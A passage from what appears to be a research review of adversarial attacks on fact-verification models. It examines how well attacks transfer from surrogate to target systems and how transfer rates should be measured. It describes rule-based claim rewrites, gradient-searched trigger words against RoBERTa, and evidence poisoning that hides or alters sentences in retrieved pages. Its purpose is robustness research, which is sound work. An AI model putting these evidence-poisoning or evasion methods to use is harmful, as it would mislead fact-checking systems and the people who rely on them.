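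A control with random edits can separate these explanations. The researcher takes the same 410 claims and changes as many words in each as the attack did, but chooses the changes without consulting any model. If the target errs on 164 claims, or 40%, the attack's 50% rate is mostly due to general fragility. If it errs on 20, or about 5%, most of the attack's rate comes from what the attacker learned on the surrogate. The control has to use the same 410 claims because a fresh sample would probably contain fewer fragile ones.

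TextFooler's test on BERT included a partial control of this kind. On SNLI, the full attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. Changing the same share of words, but choosing them at random, lowered it to 59.2%, so random choice accounted for 30.2 of the 85.4 points lost. The control is only partial because it still replaced words the way the attack does, and because it measured damage to the attacked model rather than to a model the attack was transferred to.

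In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two other controls for decision models, which select an answer from a list without writing text. They crafted 10,093 text edits against a model called Jev and tested them unchanged on five others. As controls, they sent Jev each unaltered request eight times and tried four ordinary paraphrases. On film-review sentiment, Jev never erred in the unaltered reruns, while at least one attack succeeded on 96.9% of the texts. On reports of security incidents, the attacks succeeded on 26.7% of the texts, but Jev also erred at least once on 10.0% in the unaltered reruns. Because these controls were run on Jev, the surrogate, a claim about transfer needs the same test on the target, which may vary more or less from run to run.

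An attack sometimes has little more effect than the control. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares a universal perturbation, a single change meant to work on every input, with a random one. The difference between them was at most 0.024, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in six of the seven channels measured.

### Potency and resilience

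Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, devised two scores for comparing many attacks on many systems. Both depend on the correctness rate, the share of altered examples that are grammatical, correctly labelled and valid for the task. Potency scores an attack, and resilience scores a system:

Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) Σ (1 − f(s, a)), summed over all systems s

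Resilience(s) = Σ cₐ f(s, a) / Σ cₐ, with both sums over all attacks a

Here cₐ is the correctness rate of attack a, |S| is the number of systems, and f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the claims that attack a produced. Raw potency is the same formula with cₐ set to 1.

The experiment covered six systems and five sets of altered claims, along with unmodified claims for comparison. The last column gives the Transformer system's scores. All figures are percentages.

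| Claims | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency | Transformer's FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 | 56.36 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 | – |
| Learned rules, full FEVER development set | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 | 58.26 |
| Learned rules, sample of that set | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 | 62.66 |
| Learned rules, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 | 68.67 |
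| Automatic paraphrases | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 | 44.24 |

For the rules learned on the full development set, the six systems scored 58.26, 47.85, 50.15, 46.75, 28.13 and 21.82. Their average is 42.16, so the raw potency is 100 − 42.16 = 57.84. Multiplying by the correctness rate gives the potency:

0.625 × 57.84 = 36.15

Transformer's resilience is the mean of its five scores, weighted by correctness:

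(0.895 × 56.36 + 0.625 × 58.26 + 0.55 × 62.66 + 0.5 × 68.67 + 0.34 × 44.24) / (0.895 + 0.625 + 0.55 + 0.5 + 0.34) = 170.69 / 2.91 = 58.66

Potency measures how much damage an attack does on average across systems, not whether it transfers from a given surrogate. An attack has a raw potency of 50% whether it makes all six systems err on half the claims or makes three systems err on every claim and doesn't affect the other three. The average can also include the surrogate. The researchers derived two of the sets of learned rules from the predictions of one of the six systems, and that system's errors count towards the potency of those rules.

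Potency does not subtract the errors that systems make without an attack. Unmodified claims have a raw potency of 44.79, so the rules learned on the full development set added only 13.05 points. After the correctness weighting, unmodified claims rank second, ahead of every automatic attack. Resilience also reflects a system's score after attack rather than how much that score fell, so a system that was poor to begin with gets a low value even if the attacks barely affect it.

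The paraphrases had the highest raw potency but ranked last because only 34% of them were correct. Some used synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, which made the claims nonsensical, and others replaced names that the retriever needed with pronouns.

Multiplying by the correctness rate assumes that systems err equally often on correct and incorrect examples. Of 1,000 paraphrases, about 340 would be correct and 660 incorrect, and the average system would lose credit on about 656. Those losses could include none of the correct examples or all 340 of them, so the true rate of valid success lies between 0% and 34%. The potency of 22.32% is an estimate within that range.

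### Checking each rewrite

*AtomEval* removes this uncertainty by checking the validity of each successful attack separately. Each attack rewrites a refuted claim to evade a verifier, and the rewrite is valid only if it still makes the original false assertion.

The method first splits a claim into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect whether the claim is true, such as dates, quantities, places or negation. For "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", the date is such a modifier because the evidence gives 2007. An entailment model then tests whether each original atom still follows from the rewrite, and explicit rules check details such as dates and quantities. The rewrite may contain additional material, but it fails if even one original atom is missing. For N claims that the verifier first judged correctly:

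ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[the rewrite changes the verdict]

VASR = (1/N) Σ 1[the rewrite changes the verdict and preserves every atom]

ASR stands for attack success rate, and the V adds "validity-aware".

The experiment used 400 refuted FEVER claims. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, each rewrote every claim in five styles, giving 4,000 rewrites. Two verifiers, one built on Gemma-7B and the other on BERT, judged the rewrites against unchanged evidence. The rewriting models got no feedback from either verifier.

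One claim was "Danger UXB is a desk", but the evidence describes a 1979 television series. In one style, GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim to describe Danger UXB as a television series. The verifier correctly dropped its Refuted verdict, but ASR counts this as a successful attack. In another style, GPT-4.1 mentioned the series but still called Danger UXB a type of desk. That rewrite was a valid attack, and it fooled the verifier.

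The gap between ASR and VASR was widest for rewrites that remove or weaken a constraint. Mistral-7B's rewrites of this type had an ASR of 78.40% against the Gemma verifier but a VASR of 0.27%, or one valid success in 375 claims. Against the BERT verifier, the ASR was 49.85% and the VASR was zero.

Validity checks can also reverse the ranking of attackers. With complex rewrites that add assertions or ambiguity, Mistral-7B changed the BERT verifier's verdict on 90.03% of claims, compared with 57.10% for GPT-4.1. Only 15.11% were valid successes for Mistral-7B, compared with 51.66% for GPT-4.1. A common filter based on sentence similarity misses most invalid successes. For GPT-4.1's omission attacks on the Gemma verifier, the filter lowered the success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the VASR was 2.13%.

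The atom check matched two experts' labels on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, but about 19% of the rewrites it accepted were invalid, so VASR may still be somewhat too high. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 repaired 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled the verifier, to restore the original assertion. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier.

*AtomEval* has no surrogate and does not count rewrites that fooled both verifiers, so its results contain no transfer rate. The same check could be applied to one:

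Valid transfer rate = valid rewrites that fool both models / valid rewrites that fool the surrogate

Suppose only 200 of the 410 successful edits in the invented experiment preserve the claim, and 60 of those fool the target. The valid transfer rate is then 30%, compared with 50% when all 410 edits are included. The 50% figure counts 145 of the other 210 edits (69%) as fooling the target, even though all 210 changed the correct verdict.

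Lan and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on transferred edits. They had two external language models answer each altered task and counted a success only if both still gave the original answer. This check lowered the share of texts with at least one successful edit from a range of 38.9% to 51.9% across the five targets to a range of 12.5% to 22.5%. Bosun had the lowest rate before the check and the highest after it.

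### Questions to ask about a reported rate

A reader can test a claim about transfer with six questions:

- Were both models right on the original claims, and which claims are in the denominator?
- Did the target read annotated evidence or whatever a retriever returned?
- Did every target receive the same finished edits?
- How often does the target err after random edits of the same size?
- Who checked that the expected verdict still holds for the altered text?
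- How many successful attacks, and how many separately trained surrogates, is the rate based on?

The choice of baseline can make a large loss look negligible. Transformer had a FEVER score of 56.36% on claims altered by hand-written rules. That is 0.68 points below its score of 57.04% in the original competition, and Thorne and colleagues describe the damage as marginal. But they also report that Transformer scored 73.87% on the same claims before they were altered, and against that baseline it lost 17.51 points.

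*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) excludes existing errors by counting only fakes that the target recognised before the attack. This is a fair measure of damage to one target, but when targets are compared, each is tested on its own set of examples, and a weak detector may have recognised only the easy ones. Using only examples that all the models judged correctly before the attack avoids this problem but leaves fewer examples to test.

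A retriever can also hide damage to the verifier. With annotated evidence, the label accuracy of an ESIM verifier fell by 22.92 points on the rule-altered claims, from 83.58% to 60.66%. With a retriever based on word matching, it fell by only 12.41 points, from 49.75% to 37.34%. The second drop was smaller because the retriever had already caused many errors on the unaltered claims, leaving fewer correct verdicts to overturn, not because the system was more robust. Retrieval can also add to the measured loss. The rules cut the share of correct evidence that the Transformer system found from 71.47% to 50.00%, so its loss doesn't come from the verdict step alone.

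Choosing the best attack separately for each target inflates the rate in another way. Lan and colleagues had between seven and eight edits per text on average, and their main rate counts a text as a success if any one of them works. If each of eight edits had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would work on 57% of texts. An attacker who can submit only one edit wouldn't know which to choose. The study of deepfake detectors likewise includes a worst-case measure that considers every detector except the target as a possible surrogate. This measure helps a defender who wants to know the worst outcome, but it overstates the success an attacker could expect from a surrogate chosen in advance.

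Lan and colleagues later selected 141 text edits for their benchmark, favouring those that fooled more of six models. The rates for those six are high partly because of this selection, so the researchers also tested 24 models not used in the selection, all of which made errors. Even these results apply to edits chosen because they transfer, not to the typical output of an attack.

Finally, many transfer rates come without a confidence interval. For a rate p based on m successful attacks on the surrogate, an approximate 95% interval is

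p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / m)

If 205 of the 410 attacks that fooled the surrogate also fool the target, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate is 45% to 55%. If 20 of 40 do, the interval is roughly 35% to 65%, even if the experiment began with 820 claims, because the sample includes only attacks that fooled the surrogate.

Correctness rates are uncertain for the same reason. Thorne and colleagues tested 1,000 claims per attack but checked only about 100 by hand. By the formula above, the 62.5% correctness rate of the rules learned on the full development set could lie between 53% and 72%, which puts their potency between about 31% and 42%. The range for the rules learned on a sample is about 24% to 35%. These ranges overlap, so either set of rules could be more potent. The hand-written rules clearly rank first, but the paraphrases may not rank last, since their range of 16% to 28%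 is almost the same as that of the rules learned from film reviews.

These intervals account for the choice of claims but not for randomness in training the surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares surrogates that differed only in their random seed. Among the examples that fooled at least one target, the surrogates agreed on 27% for attacks meant to cause any error and 14% for attacks meant to cause a particular wrong answer. A rate from a single surrogate may therefore reflect that training run as much as the model's design, and researchers need to repeat the attack with several trained copies to separate the two effects.

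## Transfer of altered claims between systems

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested the same altered claims on several FEVER systems. None of these systems had a graph-based verifier, so the results show only whether claim attacks transfer between older ways of combining evidence. Some researchers built their attacks from one model's mistakes, so that model acted as a surrogate. Others rewrote common phrasings in the dataset without using a model.

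### The six systems

The 2019 comparison by Thorne and colleagues, which introduced the potency and resilience scores, covered the four best systems from the first FEVER competition and two baselines.

*Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) describes NSMN, which won the competition. NSMN uses three networks of the same kind, one each for finding documents, selecting sentences and reaching the verdict. According to Soleimani and colleagues, it concatenated its evidence. Enhanced ESIM, the UKP-Athene entry, runs ESIM on each sentence and pools the resulting vectors. HexaF also uses ESIM, and Thorne reports that it combines its sentence-level results with a further model.

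The fourth system, Transformer, compares each candidate sentence with the claim separately and discards those it labels NotEnoughInfo. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, note that it handles only claims that don't require a chain of evidence. They say it had no pretraining, but Thorne reports that it started from the weights of OpenAI's 2018 pretrained language model.

The two baselines share a retriever based on word matching. One uses ESIM as its verifier and the other uses Decomposable Attention, an older network that aligns the words of two texts.

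The six systems also differ in their retrievers, encoders and training, so a difference in their losses may not come from how they combine evidence.

### Rules learned from NSMN

Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules, or SEARs, are replacement rules learned from a model's mistakes. To find them, the method paraphrases each claim by translating it into another language and back. It then looks for paraphrases that change the surrogate's label and extracts the changes in wording as rules. Finally, it keeps a small set of rules that cause errors on many claims and don't duplicate one another.

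Thorne and colleagues learned one set of rules from NSMN's predictions on 9,999 development claims, which took more than two months. They applied the rules to a separate test split and gave the altered claims to all six systems. For comparison, they also applied the original SEARs rules, which were learned from a classifier of film reviews.

The table gives FEVER scores in percent. The scores on development claims come from Thorne and Vlachos, and the rest come from Thorne and colleagues.

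| System | Original competition | Development claims | After NSMN rules | After film-review rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN (surrogate) | 63.98 | 66.59 | 47.85 | 64.56 |
| HexaF | 62.34 | 69.42 | 50.15 | 62.86 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 61.32 | 62.39 | 46.75 | 62.26 |
| Transformer | 57.04 | 72.99 | 58.26 | 68.67 |
| Baseline with ESIM | 36.87 | 33.72 | 28.13 | 31.03 |
| Baseline with Decomposable Attention | 27.71 | 28.63 | 21.82 | 26.43 |

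NSMN scored 16.13 points lower than in the competition, Enhanced ESIM 14.57 lower and HexaF 12.19 lower, while Transformer scored 1.22 higher. Thorne and colleagues therefore wrote that the rules had a positive effect on Transformer. On this reading, the attack transferred to the two other ESIM-based competition systems but not to Transformer, which has a different architecture.

However, the competition used a different test set from the split that Thorne and colleagues altered. The six systems averaged 55.21% on unmodified claims from that split, which is closer to their average on the development claims (55.62%) than to their competition average (51.54%). The development scores are therefore the better baseline. Against them, Transformer lost 14.73 points, Enhanced ESIM 15.64, NSMN 18.74 and HexaF 19.27. HexaF's loss may be too high because its developers included development data in its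 training. It is unclear why Transformer did so much worse in the competition than on the development claims.

The retained drop, calculated here as each system's loss in FEVER score as a percentage of NSMN's, is 79% for Transformer, 83% for Enhanced ESIM and 103% for HexaF. Transformer thus lost nearly four fifths as much as NSMN, even though it judges one sentence at a time and the rules were based on the mistakes of NSMN, which concatenates the evidence.

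The film-review rules serve as a rough control because they change wording in the same way but have nothing to do with NSMN. They lowered NSMN's score by only 2.03 points and Enhanced ESIM's by 0.13. The NSMN rules lowered every system's score by more than the film-review rules did. The difference was 16.71 points for NSMN and between 10.41 and 15.51 points for the other three competition systems. Most of the loss therefore came from something specific to the rules learned on FEVER claims. This could be because those rules fit the phrasing of FEVER claims better, rather than because of a flaw in how NSMN processes claims.

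More seriously, only 62.5% of the claims altered by the NSMN rules were correct. Some rules replaced "a" with "the", which could make a claim nonsensical, and others deleted words such as "only", which could change its proper label. If NSMN still scored 66.59% on the correct claims, these alone would contribute 41.62 points to its overall score, and it would need credit for only about one in six of the incorrect claims to reach the observed 47.85. Incorrect claims could therefore account for NSMN's entire drop in score and, by the same calculation, for those of HexaF, Enhanced ESIM and Transformer.

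The results for the film-review rules make this extreme case less likely. Only half of the claims those rules produced were correct, yet most systems scored close to their baselines, so systems often give the expected answer to a defective claim. But this may not hold for other rules, which produce different defects. Without scores for the correct claims alone, the experiment can't show how much of the shared loss is valid transfer.

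A faster version of the attack learned its rules from 1,000 development claims in about a day. Under these rules, scores fell to 53.35% for NSMN, 55.06% for HexaF, 48.05% for Enhanced ESIM and 62.66% for Transformer. Each model scored at least 10 points below its development score, but the correctness rate was only 55%.

### Several surrogates

In a 2022 thesis, Thorne repeated the experiment with three fact-verification surrogates: BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The targets were the four competition systems and a newer pipeline with RoBERTa as its verifier. Each set of rules produced 5,000 test claims. The table gives the percentage of correct claims in a hand-checked sample, followed by each target's FEVER score.

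| Source of the rules | Correct claims | RoBERTa pipeline | Transformer | NSMN | HexaF | Enhanced ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27.5 | 52.99 | 53.69 | 49.19 | 48.55 | 47.69 |
| ESIM | 19.6 | 51.69 | 52.67 | 46.19 | 46.91 | 46.97 |
| Decomposable Attention | 18.3 | 49.03 | 46.89 | 43.37 | 42.93 | 40.81 |
| Film-review classifier | 66.9 | 69.29 | 68.91 | 63.91 | 63.09 | 60.23 |

There is only weak evidence that attacks transfer mainly between similar architectures. If they did, the ESIM rules should do particular harm to NSMN, HexaF and Enhanced ESIM, which Thorne groups together as ESIM-based. The ESIM rules lowered the scores of these three systems by 3.00, 1.64 and 0.72 points more than the BERT rules did, but they also lowered the RoBERTa pipeline's score by an extra 1.30 points and Transformer's by an extra 1.02.

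The rules learned from Decomposable Attention lowered every target's score the most. This is the opposite of the TextFooler result, in which attacks crafted against the most accurate model transferred best. But the rules that lowered scores more also produced a higher share of incorrect claims. One rule learned on a FEVER model replaced the full stop with ", not a movie", which was often ungrammatical and rarely supported by the evidence. The matrix shows that the same altered text lowers many systems' scores, but it can't show which surrogate produces the most transferable valid attacks, because there were roughly three to four incorrect claims for every correct one.

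Another attack in the thesis translated each claim into another language and back, without using a verifier. Of the resulting claims, 79.4% were correct. The five systems averaged 53.70% on them, compared with 62.96% on unmodified claims, a loss of 9.26 points. The BERT rules caused a larger loss of 12.54 points, but only 27.5% of their claims were correct. Targeting a model therefore lowered the average by only 3.28 points more than ordinary paraphrasing did.

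### Rules written from the dataset

Thorne and colleagues counted the most common claim patterns in FEVER's training data and wrote 61 rules by hand to rephrase them. Nineteen rules preserve the meaning, such as one that turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". Another 19 add a simple negation, and 23 combine a negation with new phrasing, as in "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". The negating rules swap the labels Supported and Refuted, and all the rules keep the original evidence.

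These rules produced correct claims far more often than the learned ones. They failed when a pattern matched a sentence the researchers hadn't anticipated. For example, "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" became "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

The next table compares the altered claims with the original claims that the rules changed, which avoids the baseline problem of the SEARs test. Evidence recall is the percentage of annotated evidence that the system found. The verifiers in the last two rows received the annotated evidence directly.

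| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Evidence recall before | Evidence recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75.58 | 57.26 | 18.32 | 71.47 | 50.00 |
| NSMN | 70.27 | 50.35 | 19.92 | 78.07 | 71.62 |
| HexaF | 74.67 | 51.35 | 23.32 | 80.78 | 75.98 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 67.56 | 36.84 | 30.72 | 86.04 | 80.93 |
| Decomposable Attention, annotated evidence | 82.38 | 62.56 | 19.82 | – | – |
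| ESIM, annotated evidence | 83.58 | 60.66 | 22.92 | – | – |

The rules mostly reorder words and add common ones such as "there" and "called", which have little effect on a retriever that matches keywords. NSMN, HexaF and Enhanced ESIM lost only 5 to 6 points of evidence recall but 20 to 31 points of accuracy. This gap, together with the losses of about 20 and 23 points on annotated evidence, shows that the verifiers themselves handled the new phrasings badly.

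Systems that reach a separate verdict on each evidence sentence, pool sentence vectors, or join the sentences into one input all shared the weakness. The two systems with the largest losses, HexaF and Enhanced ESIM, both process sentences separately and merge the results with a learned component. But Transformer also processes sentences separately and lost the least, so separate processing doesn't explain the larger losses.

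Thorne later wrote 103 rules and tested newer encoders on annotated evidence. Accuracy fell by 27.68 points for ESIM, 23.41 for BERT and 19.55 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more extensive pretraining, so the difference in training affected how much accuracy fell. None of these attacks used a surrogate, so the results are evidence of a shared weakness to unfamiliar phrasing but do not measure a transfer rate.

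### Why Transformer kept its score

Transformer's performance fell less than that of the other competition systems, even though it lost far more of its evidence. Thorne and colleagues found that it mostly answered NotEnoughInfo on the altered claims. This could happen because unfamiliar phrasing makes its sentence selector more likely to label a useful sentence NotEnoughInfo and discard it. If it discards every sentence, the system has no evidence for a verdict of Supported or Refuted. The evidence figures fit this account, since recall fell sharply while precision, the share of returned sentences that were correct, rose from 95.42% to 97.93%.

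A system that answers NotEnoughInfo by default limits how far its score can fall, because this label is correct for a third of the claims in a balanced test set and requires no evidence.

In an invented example, a test set has 300 claims for each label, and a system classifies 210 of each correctly, or 70%. An attack makes it switch to NotEnoughInfo on 100 of the Supported claims and 100 of the Refuted claims it had classified correctly. The system also gives this answer more often on the NotEnoughInfo claims, so its correct answers there rise to 280. Its overall accuracy falls to 55.6% (110 + 110 + 280 = 500 of 900 claims), while its accuracy on the Supported and Refuted claims alone falls to 36.7%.

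An earlier experiment by Thorne and Vlachos, which used 65 rules to alter claims, shows the same pattern in real data. On rephrasings that kept the label, the Transformer system's accuracy fell from 74.00% to 58.61%, the best result after the attack among the four competition systems. On complex negations, its accuracy fell from 69.27% to 30.02%, the worst result of the four. The negation test included only Supported and Refuted claims, so a prediction of NotEnoughInfo was always wrong.

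Enhanced ESIM had the opposite problem, mostly answering Supported on altered claims. It ranked last on the label-preserving rephrasings (40.32%) but first on the complex negations (53.00%). A robustness ranking can therefore depend on the mix of labels in the test, so Transformer's smaller overall loss is not good evidence that judging sentences separately protects a verifier from altered claims.

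### FEVER 2.0

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with three phases. Builders submitted systems, breakers wrote new claims to defeat them, and fixers tried to repair the weaknesses. The breakers could choose from eight targets: the four competition systems discussed above, the original FEVER baseline and three new systems.

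Breaker teams could test their attacks in advance. Twice a day, a team could submit 50 trial claims and receive the FEVER scores of all eight target systems. Teams could therefore keep the ideas that worked on all of them, so a high error rate across systems doesn't show that an attack developed on one system transferred to the others.

The table gives each system's FEVER score on ordinary test claims and its resilience, which is its FEVER score on the breakers' claims. The ordinary scores differ by up to about 0.3 points from the competition scores in the 2019 comparison.

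| System | Ordinary claims | Breakers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| HexaF | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| NSMN | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

DOMLIN and CUNLP, two of the newcomers, used BERT and had the best ordinary scores, but both lost more than 30 points on the breakers' claims. GPLSI kept the document retriever and verifier of Enhanced ESIM and replaced only the sentence selector. It scored 3.51 points lower than Enhanced ESIM on ordinary claims and 5.72 points lower on the breakers' claims. So two systems with the same verifier can differ noticeably under attack because they retrieve different evidence.

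Thorne and colleagues also averaged the results over the eight systems for each type of attack, counting only correct claims. The ± figures show how much the systems varied.

| Attack | FEVER score | Label accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several linked facts | 31.54 ± 13.19 | 51.64 ± 7.18 | 130 |
| Several linked facts with dates | 8.33 ± 2.08 | 24.48 ± 16.98 | 24 |
| Reworded dates | 27.53 ± 6.07 | 34.18 ± 4.50 | 94 |
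| Replaced words | 28.87 ± 6.79 | 29.08 ± 9.28 | 71 |
| Two claims joined | 38.25 ± 18.01 | 42.50 ± 15.93 | 50 |
| Comparisons of regions | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 16.12 ± 17.08 | 38 |
| Text from a language model | 38.07 ± 13.29 | 40.63 ± 11.04 | 44 |
| Paraphrased Wikipedia sentences | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 43.06 ± 19.59 | 9 |

The two zero scores have different causes. Team NbAuzDrLqg's comparisons of regions required a chain of reasoning about the sizes of geographic areas, and the systems rarely chose the right label. On team TMLab's paraphrased Wikipedia sentences, a sample of only nine claims, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time but never retrieved the right evidence.

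### Several facts, dates and replaced words

The CUNLP team built the first five attacks in the table, and *DeSePtion* describes how. Most of these attacks change what a verifier has to work out, so they test for missing skills more than for sensitivity to wording.

To create claims about several linked facts, the team extended an existing claim with information from a second page. To "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film", they added that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. Checking the new claim requires both the film's page and the director's. The shared-task systems gave a wrong label or incomplete evidence for 88% of the Supported claims of this kind and 93% of the Refuted ones.

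For dates, simple rules turned "in 2001" into "4 years before 2005" or "before 2008". The hardest claims combined dates with linked facts. One was that Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when Indiana became a state. To check this, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that he died in 1841 and compare this with Indiana's admission in 1816. The failure rate was 98% for both Supported and Refuted claims, though only five were Refuted.

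Word replacement was the only CUNLP attack built on a model. Hidey and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier on claims with their annotated evidence, then searched for word substitutions that made it misclassify claims, such as "established" for "created". They used a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants and repeatedly recombines the most successful. The team removed ungrammatical and mislabelled claims by hand, which makes this a better test of valid transfer than the SEARs rules. The shared-task systems failed on 70% of the Supported claims, 70% of the Refuted claims and 38% of the NotEnoughInfo claims.

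The published results don't include the systems' scores on the same claims before the substitutions, but a rough estimate is possible. The eight systems failed on 41.66% of ordinary claims on average and on 71.13% of the word-replacement claims. If the original claims were of ordinary difficulty and the substitutions corrected no earlier mistakes, the attack overturned

(71.13 − 41.66) / (100 − 41.66) = 50.5%

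of the results that had been right. This resembles a transfer rate of about one half, but there was no control with random synonyms, and the team had access to the targets' scores while preparing its claims.

Hidey and colleagues also compared two systems of their own, which used the same fine-tuned BERT features but combined evidence differently. The first concatenated and pooled the sentence representations, then gave one verdict. The second gave a new verdict each time it added a sentence, then averaged the verdicts. On joined claims such as "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author", label accuracy was 16.95% with the first system and 40.68% with the second. Evidence recall was 92.0% for both, so better retrieval can't explain the difference.

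On claims with replaced words, the second system had higher evidence recall than the first (75.71% versus 65.71%) but lower label accuracy (29.76% versus 33.33%). Changing how the system combined evidence helped with a claim that made two assertions but not with replaced words. The systems also differed in training and document ranking, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, the result is what one would expect if replaced words cause errors in the encoder, before the sentences are combined.

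With the second system, evidence recall on claims with several linked facts rose from 29.07% to 45.35%, but label accuracy fell from 55.81% to 33.72%. Hidey and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence.

### Universal trigger words

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, looked for single words that would mislead a verifier when placed in front of many different claims. They had white-box access to a RoBERTa verifier that they had fine-tuned on FEVER. The search starts with the word "a" and estimates how replacing it with each word w in the vocabulary would change the model's loss, a measure of error, for a chosen wrong label:

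estimated change = (e_w − e_a)ᵀ ∇L

Here e_w and e_a are the vectors for the new word and the current one, and ∇L is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the current vector. The word with the lowest value pushes the verifier most strongly towards the wrong label. The search averages the gradient over many claims so that the chosen word works on claims in general.

The ten best triggers for each label change lowered the verifier's macro F1 score from 0.866 to 0.602. This score is an average over the three labels and falls with both missed and false predictions. Triggers meant to turn Supported into Refuted lowered the score on Supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060. But many of the best triggers were words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which can reverse a claim's meaning and make the new verdict correct.

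To keep triggers from reversing a claim's meaning, Atanasova and colleagues added a second model that measured the similarity between the original claim and the claim with the trigger. With this constraint, the overall score fell only to 0.763, and the score for the change from Supported to Refuted fell to 0.702. However, the strongest trigger for that change was "never", so the constraint did not prevent every reversal of meaning.

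GPT-2, an early text-generating model, was then used to write complete claims that contained trigger words. The verifier misclassified one of these, "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", even though it was generated from an evidence sentence that supports it. On 156 claims written with the constrained triggers, the verifier's macro F1 was 0.635. Two annotators rated the quality of the claims and assigned their true labels, and a third settled disagreements.

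Atanasova and colleagues tested both the triggers and the generated claims only on the RoBERTa verifier they had used to find the triggers, so the experiment provides no evidence of transfer between models. The triggers are called "universal" because one word works on many claims.

The same paper includes a small cross-system result in the other direction. Its RoBERTa verifier was tested on development claims from FEVER 2.0, which the breakers had written before this verifier existed. The paper reports macro F1 scores of 0.600 and 0.644 for its own generated claims and the FEVER 2.0 claims, but its wording is inconsistent about which set was harder. Both scores are more than 0.2 below the 0.866 on ordinary claims. The breakers' claims were therefore difficult even for a verifier they were not designed to attack, though many required several facts or date arithmetic and would be hard for almost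 any verifier of that period.

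## Evidence altered against a single-sentence model and tested on graph models

None of the systems in the claim experiments had a graph-based verifier. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) tested several, altering the evidence instead of the claims. Its surrogate model judges a claim against one evidence sentence at a time, while its main target, KGAT, passes information between up to five retrieved sentences. KGAT judged 89.0% of supported claims correctly before the attacks and 25.9% to 68.9% afterwards, depending on the attack.

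### The attacker's position

The attacker in this experiment edits the pages that a fact-checking system uses as evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz took the idea from real Wikipedia edits that deleted political scandals and incriminating information, or changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". The first kind of edit, camouflaging, hides the sentence needed to check a claim. The second, planting, adds a statement that agrees with a false claim.

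Camouflaging applies only to supported and refuted claims, because a claim labelled NotEnoughInfo has no deciding sentence to hide. Deleting the deciding sentence might look suspicious, so the attacker replaces it with an altered version that the system no longer finds or cannot use.

The attacker has a retriever and a verifier, and so does the defender. An attack has four steps:

1. The attacker's retriever ranks the sentences for a claim and returns the top five.
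2. The attacker alters some or all of them.
3. The altered sentences replace the originals in the evidence collection.
4. The defender's retriever searches the altered collection and passes five sentences to KGAT, which gives a verdict.

The attacker doesn't need to know which sentences the FEVER annotators marked as evidence. However, attacks that use a surrogate verifier require the claim's correct label, because they are designed to push the model away from that verdict.

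The attacker never has access to the defender's verifier or knows its design, but in the main experiment the attacker has the defender's retriever. The altered text in that experiment therefore has to transfer to a different verifier but not to a different retriever.

For the surrogate, Abdelnabi and Fritz fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on claims paired with single sentences of annotated evidence. For NotEnoughInfo claims, they used the three highest-ranked retrieved sentences. The surrogate closely resembles BERT-Pair. The main version of KGAT also uses BERT-base as its encoder, so a BERT surrogate and this target start from the same pretrained model and differ mainly in how they combine evidence.

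### How the attacks hide a sentence

The synonym attack, which the paper calls lexical variation, swaps words for near neighbours in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words used in similar ways lie close together. It generates many altered sentences and keeps those that push the surrogate model, RoBERTa-base, furthest towards the opposite verdict, such as Refuted for a supported claim. Each word has the same GloVe neighbours regardless of context, so the results can be clumsy. For example, "the second female governor of Texas" became "the second daughters governors du Texas".

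Contextual replacement takes the rest of the sentence into account. It first measures how much each word w in a sentence s matters to a BERT surrogate:

I(w) = o(s) − o(s with w masked)

Here o is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label. For example, if hiding "Scotland" lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the word scores 0.60 and becomes an early candidate for replacement. A second copy of BERT, still in its original fill-in-the-blank form, then suggests words that fit the gap. The attack keeps the suggestions that most harm the surrogate's prediction and may change at most 15% of the tokens.

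One claim described James VI and I as a leading supporter of a joint parliament for Scotland and England. The attack turned the matching evidence sentence into "He was a broad activist of a single legislature for Britain and Ireland". The altered sentence reads better than the one about Texas, but it no longer has the original meaning.

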